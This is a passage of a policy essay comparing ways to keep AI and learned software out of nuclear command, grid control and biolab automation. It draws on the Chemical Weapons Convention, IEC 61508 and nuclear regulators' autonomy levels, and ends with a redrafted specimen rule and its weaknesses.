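Schelling's argument for a bright line fits AI less well than gas. Soldiers know when someone has gassed them, but a rival can't see whether a launch centre contains a learned model, so only the side bound by the rule can tell whether it has broken it. The argument keeps more of its force within one country, where inspectors can demand access.

A blanket ban would also remove tools that make dangerous work safer. Nuclear workers handle some radioactive material through gloves built into a sealed cabinet. The three regulators suggest that the risk of an AI system damaging the cabinet may be negligible compared with the benefit of keeping people away from the radiation. More speculatively, a commentary in NATO's magazine argues that AI could make nuclear weapons more accurate, and that countries with more accurate weapons can manage with fewer. But more accurate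 weapons are also better at destroying an enemy's missiles in a first strike, which could make a crisis more dangerous.

The same commentary warns that a ban could cover old automation. The 2023 bill in the US Congress defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Since the early 1970s, some American missiles have carried several warheads and sent each to a different target without anyone steering them. A court would probably hold that people had selected those targets before launch, but drafters shouldn't rely on a court to interpret "select" that way.

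A ban on AI would also give suppliers good reason to relabel their systems as "advanced analytics". Systems that read handwriting are already called optical character recognition, as an engineer's blog post, Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, points out, and few people now think of them as AI.

Governments relabel AI too. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, both terms refer to the same technologies and systems. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and the new term has the old legal meaning for now. But the order also gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new statutory definition. If an exclusion rule simply cited the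 U.S. Code's definition, Congress could later widen or narrow the ban while appearing only to update the vocabulary.

### Reserving an act to people

A function ban reserves a specific task, such as ordering a nuclear launch, for people and applies to every kind of software. A supplier therefore can't avoid the ban by claiming that its product isn't AI.

The hard part of a narrower rule is defining the act it reserves for people. The American nuclear launch bills already differ on whether to protect "deciding" or "executing" a launch. On the grid, most of the obvious acts can't be reserved for people, because relays have to open breakers before a person can react. A drafter could reserve a slower act, such as changing the settings of protection equipment. Relays could then still trip without delay, but no program could rewrite the limits at which they trip. Some modern relays already switch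 between groups of settings automatically, so the rule would also have to let them switch among settings an engineer has approved.

Function bans also do not cover the steps leading up to the act they reserve for humans. A rule that only the president may order a launch would still allow software to assemble everything the president reads.

### The chemical weapons model

Factories use phosgene to make plastics, and armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to ban the weapon without closing the factories. It therefore defines chemical weapons very widely and makes an exception based on purpose.

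In the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" to people or animals. It doesn't matter where the chemical came from or how anyone made it. Toxic chemicals count as weapons except where the owner intends them for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are:

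- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on poisoning people
- law enforcement, including riot control

The Convention also has lists of particular chemicals, called schedules, which determine what inspectors check. The ban itself extends beyond these lists, so a poison invented tomorrow would be illegal as a weapon without being added to a schedule.

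A similar rule for software might read: "Software in a covered setting is prohibited except for permitted purposes, as long as its type and access are consistent with them." A broad definition of software would do little harm, because forecasting demand and protecting a power line would be permitted purposes. The rule would limit access instead of quantity. A chatbot that drafts memos doesn't need a connection to the launch network, so one with that connection would break the rule whatever its owner said about it. A language model working on harmless proteins would break it if the model could also order anthrax.

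A rule based on purpose shifts the argument from what AI is to what each program is for, and purposes can be hard to define. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an incapacitating gas, which killed more than a hundred hostages. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention disputed whether its law enforcement exception covered such gases until 2021, when they voted that it did not. For nuclear warning, the dispute would start at once. One government would list "detecting an attack" as a permitted purpose for learned software, and another would consider that the use most in need of a ban.

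A limit on access is also easier to dodge than a limit on quantity. An administrator can narrow a program's access just before an inspection, but a plant with forty tonnes too much phosgene would have to move the excess somewhere else.

### What the safety standard says about AI

An approval regime keeps a system out until someone has shown that it is safe enough, rather than listing forbidden acts or permitted purposes. Engineers have long worked this way with ordinary control software, largely under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down an overheating boiler.

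The standard grades safety functions by how reliably they must work. A function that acts only when needed may fail up to about one time in ten at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, one in 100 at SIL 2, one in 1,000 at SIL 3 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4. Higher levels require developers to use stricter methods.

The standard's wording is milder than a ban, although *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes AI as previously "forbidden" in industries that follow it. Analog Devices reports that the 2010 edition marks AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and recommends neither for nor against it at SIL 1. The entry covers only "artificial intelligence – fault correction", meaning the use of AI to respond to faults in a running system, and it predates the spread of modern neural networks. A developer may still use a "not recommended" technique, but has to justify the choice and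 get the safety assessor's agreement. Elsewhere the standard calls AI a "very efficient" way to support supervisory actions.

Those few lines give an assessor little guidance. In 2022, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards-making, found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508. It also noted that there were no plans to add any in the revision then under way.

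The committees wrote a separate technical report instead, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which appeared in 2024. Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) summarises its scope as three arrangements:

- AI inside a safety function, for instance a neural network that decides when to stop a machine
- a conventional safety function that guards equipment run by AI
- AI used to design or develop a safety function

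Guarding AI with conventional equipment is the most useful arrangement for an exclusion rule. A learned program may run a turbine while a simple device that the program can't alter shuts the turbine down if it spins too fast. The engineer then has to prove that the simple device works and can treat the learned program as unreliable. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the report's contents, also lists backup components and "supervision with constraints" among the control measures.

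The technical report contains guidance and no requirements, although Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that courts may still treat it as a sign of good practice. Ladkin's main objection is that the report treats AI as an oracle, a learned model that holds knowledge and that an ordinary program consults to produce, say, a prediction. NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces, so that a pilot could fly normally after losing some of those surfaces, but no ordinary program stood between the network's output and the controls in the way the report describes. A learned controller that keeps a grid's voltage steady could have the same design, in which case the guidance would fit it badly.

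Ladkin adds that standard methods for checking software mostly work on explicit logic but not on a trained "black box". An engineer could in theory test the box from outside. The arithmetic is the same as for accident-free years: it would take about 300 trials without a failure to show SIL 2 with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 to show SIL 4. The trials would have to resemble the emergencies the system will meet, and Ladkin describes such statistical evidence as controversial for safety software.

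A draft amendment described in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* would slightly loosen a railway standard. It would state that AI has potential in areas that aren't critical to safety, and clarify that a table of recommended techniques does not strictly apply to support tools. A similar rule would let a language model help an engineer test a signalling program but not run the signals.

### How nuclear regulators grade autonomy

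Civil nuclear power is the closest thing to a working example, since its regulators already decide which software may go near a reactor. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* of 2023 sets out five "notional" levels:

| Level | Name | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | People, or conventional equipment |
| 1 | Insight | A person, assisted by a machine |
| 2 | Collaboration | A person, who vets and carries out the machine's recommendations |
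| 3 | Operation | A machine, supervised by a person |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | A machine, with no human intervention |

The NRC forbids none of the levels, though higher ones "may require greater regulatory scrutiny". It also separates automation from autonomy. An automated system follows rules that people set in advance, such as shutting down a reactor when a measurement passes its limit. Training on data determines what an autonomous system does and when. This distinction puts a fixed relay at Level 0, where most engineers would want it, but it would also put hand-written launch software there. A scale made for reactors would therefore serve nuclear command badly. The agency issued another AI strategic plan in September 2025, so the 2023 levels may not be final.

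The joint 2024 paper adds a second scale, the significance of a failure, and so divides AI systems into four regions. If a failure could seriously affect safety but people have time to check the output, as with software that helps design a safety system, the paper calls for a robust verification process. If people can't check it in time, as with AI that optimises reactor control and protection, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to limit the damage. For some uses of AI, the consequences may be so high that "it would be very challenging to justify its use". This is the closest the three regulators come to a ban, and the paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

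One of their examples shows that sorting systems by consequence can miss indirect risks from a system whose mistakes seem unlikely to hurt anybody. An AI system studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than intended.

Recent work points towards a cautious expansion of AI in the nuclear industry. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, describes a seven-month project with nuclear companies on two uses of machine learning: reading X-ray images of welds and sorting radioactive waste. ONR found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation, though it made no formal decision. In the weld project, the software had little to learn from because good manufacturers produce so few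 defects. ONR also cites research that has so far found no suitable way to assure AI where its failure would have significant consequences, but it sees signs that a careful overall design, with conventional equipment around the AI, may be enough in some applications.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission seems in no hurry to write special rules for AI. Matt Dennis, who leads its AI work, told a meeting in February 2025 that current regulations were "fairly flexible enough" to adapt, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). But a review identified 71 regulatory guides with potential gaps, some of which imply that a person will carry out a task. Dennis's *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025) lists new guidance documents among the preferred remedies, and new regulations and reliance on existing AI standards among the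 less desirable ones.

Defenders of a bright line will notice that a government fund for promoting AI paid for the British project, whose stated aims were to "accelerate" deployment and to move gradually towards uses with more autonomy and more serious consequences. That may be sensible for welds, but it is also how a regime without a fixed limit would be expected to drift.

### The specimen rule, redrafted

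A better rule can borrow from all three approaches, because the three settings differ so much. This is one attempt:

1. **Definitions.** "Software" means any program, however people made it. "Learned software" means software that owes any of its behaviour to fitting to data, even if someone later rewrote the result by hand.
2. **Reserved functions.**
   - (a) Only people may order the use of a nuclear weapon or transfer the authority to order it.
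   - (b) Nobody may present a nuclear attack to a leader as confirmed unless two kinds of sensor have detected it and no learned software has processed the data from both.
   - (c) Learned software may not send a command to covered grid equipment unless a person has approved that command.
   - (d) Software may not start an experiment on covered biological material unless a qualified person has approved the protocol.
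3. **Harm trigger.** Clauses 2(a) and 2(b) always apply. Grid equipment is covered if one command or update could disrupt 1,500 megawatts within 15 minutes, counting all the equipment it reaches. Biological material is covered if it is on the official list of dangerous agents, or if it contains newly designed DNA that has not passed screening.
4. **Exceptions.** A regulator may exempt learned software from clause 2(c) for up to three years at a time, if separate equipment with fixed settings keeps its commands within safe limits. Nobody may grant any other exception.
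5. **Duty to show compliance.** The operator must show, from the layout of its networks and machinery, that no forbidden command can reach the equipment. It must report updates that add learned software, and test the people who approve commands by planting errors.

The narrower rule doesn't use the word "AI". Where a machine's role would be unacceptable however well it worked, the rule applies to all software. It singles out learned software only where older automation has to keep running. A demand forecast made by fitting a straight line to past data counts as learned, but this places no burden on the grid company unless the forecast starts sending commands.

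The table compares the redraft with purer versions of each approach. Under the function ban, only humans may order a launch, transfer launch authority, change grid protection settings or start experiments on listed germs. The purpose test covers all software and permits equipment protection, forecasting, office work and peaceful research. Under the approval regime, a system only has to be reliable enough for its job.

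| Test system | Blanket ban | Function ban | Purpose test | Approval regime | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relay with fixed settings | Depends on the definition of AI | Allowed | Allowed | Approved under existing standards | Allowed |
| 2. Neural-network demand forecast | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Probably approved, since planners can check it | Allowed |
| 3. Learned missile-warning classifier | Forbidden | Allowed | **Arguable**: is warning a permitted purpose? | Hard to approve, since crews have little time to check | Allowed, with an independent second sensor |
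| 4. Hand-written launch-authority rules | Depends on the definition of AI | Forbidden | Forbidden | **Could be approved** | Forbidden |
| 5. Language model that orders experiments | Forbidden in laboratories with dangerous germs | Needs a person for listed germs | Allowed, if its access suits the research | Probably approved, with limits on materials | Needs a person for covered material |
| 6. Chatbot for memos | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, with no access to launch systems | Probably exempt | Allowed |

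The approval regime produces its worst result with the launch-authority software. The program is short and written entirely by people, so an engineer might well prove that it does exactly what its designers intended, and the regime could then approve it. But reliability is a poor reason to let software transfer the power to start a nuclear war.

### Where the redraft still fails

A machine-learning model that forecasts the next few minutes can fall outside clause 2(c), because the dispatch program that uses the forecast sends the commands. Changing "send" to "send or influence" would cover the model, but it would also cover the day-ahead forecast.

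The memo chatbot remains legal, and it might wrongly report that a rival has moved its missiles. Clause 2(b) protects the confirmation of an attack but not the weeks of reading that shape what a leader expects to see. The redraft also doesn't cover a novice who follows a chatbot's instructions in a laboratory, because a person starts the experiment, and only controls on the materials would help in that case.

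An inspector who has only the finished code still can't recognise a learned decision tree that someone has retyped as ordinary rules. The 1,500-megawatt trigger exempts a 1,400-megawatt failure in a freezing city. The exception in clause 4 has a subtler weakness, because commands that are safe for each generator separately may be unsafe when hundreds of generators respond at once, as the disconnections in Spain showed. No rival government could verify compliance with any of the nuclear clauses.

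The redraft also loses much of the specimen rule's appeal. It replaces fourteen words with five clauses, and lobbyists can push to change each one separately, asking for 2,000 megawatts instead of 1,500 or five years instead of three. A legislature could limit the damage by passing clause 2(a) as a separate law. That clause is a single sentence and needs no definition of AI, and a dispute over megawatts could not delay it.
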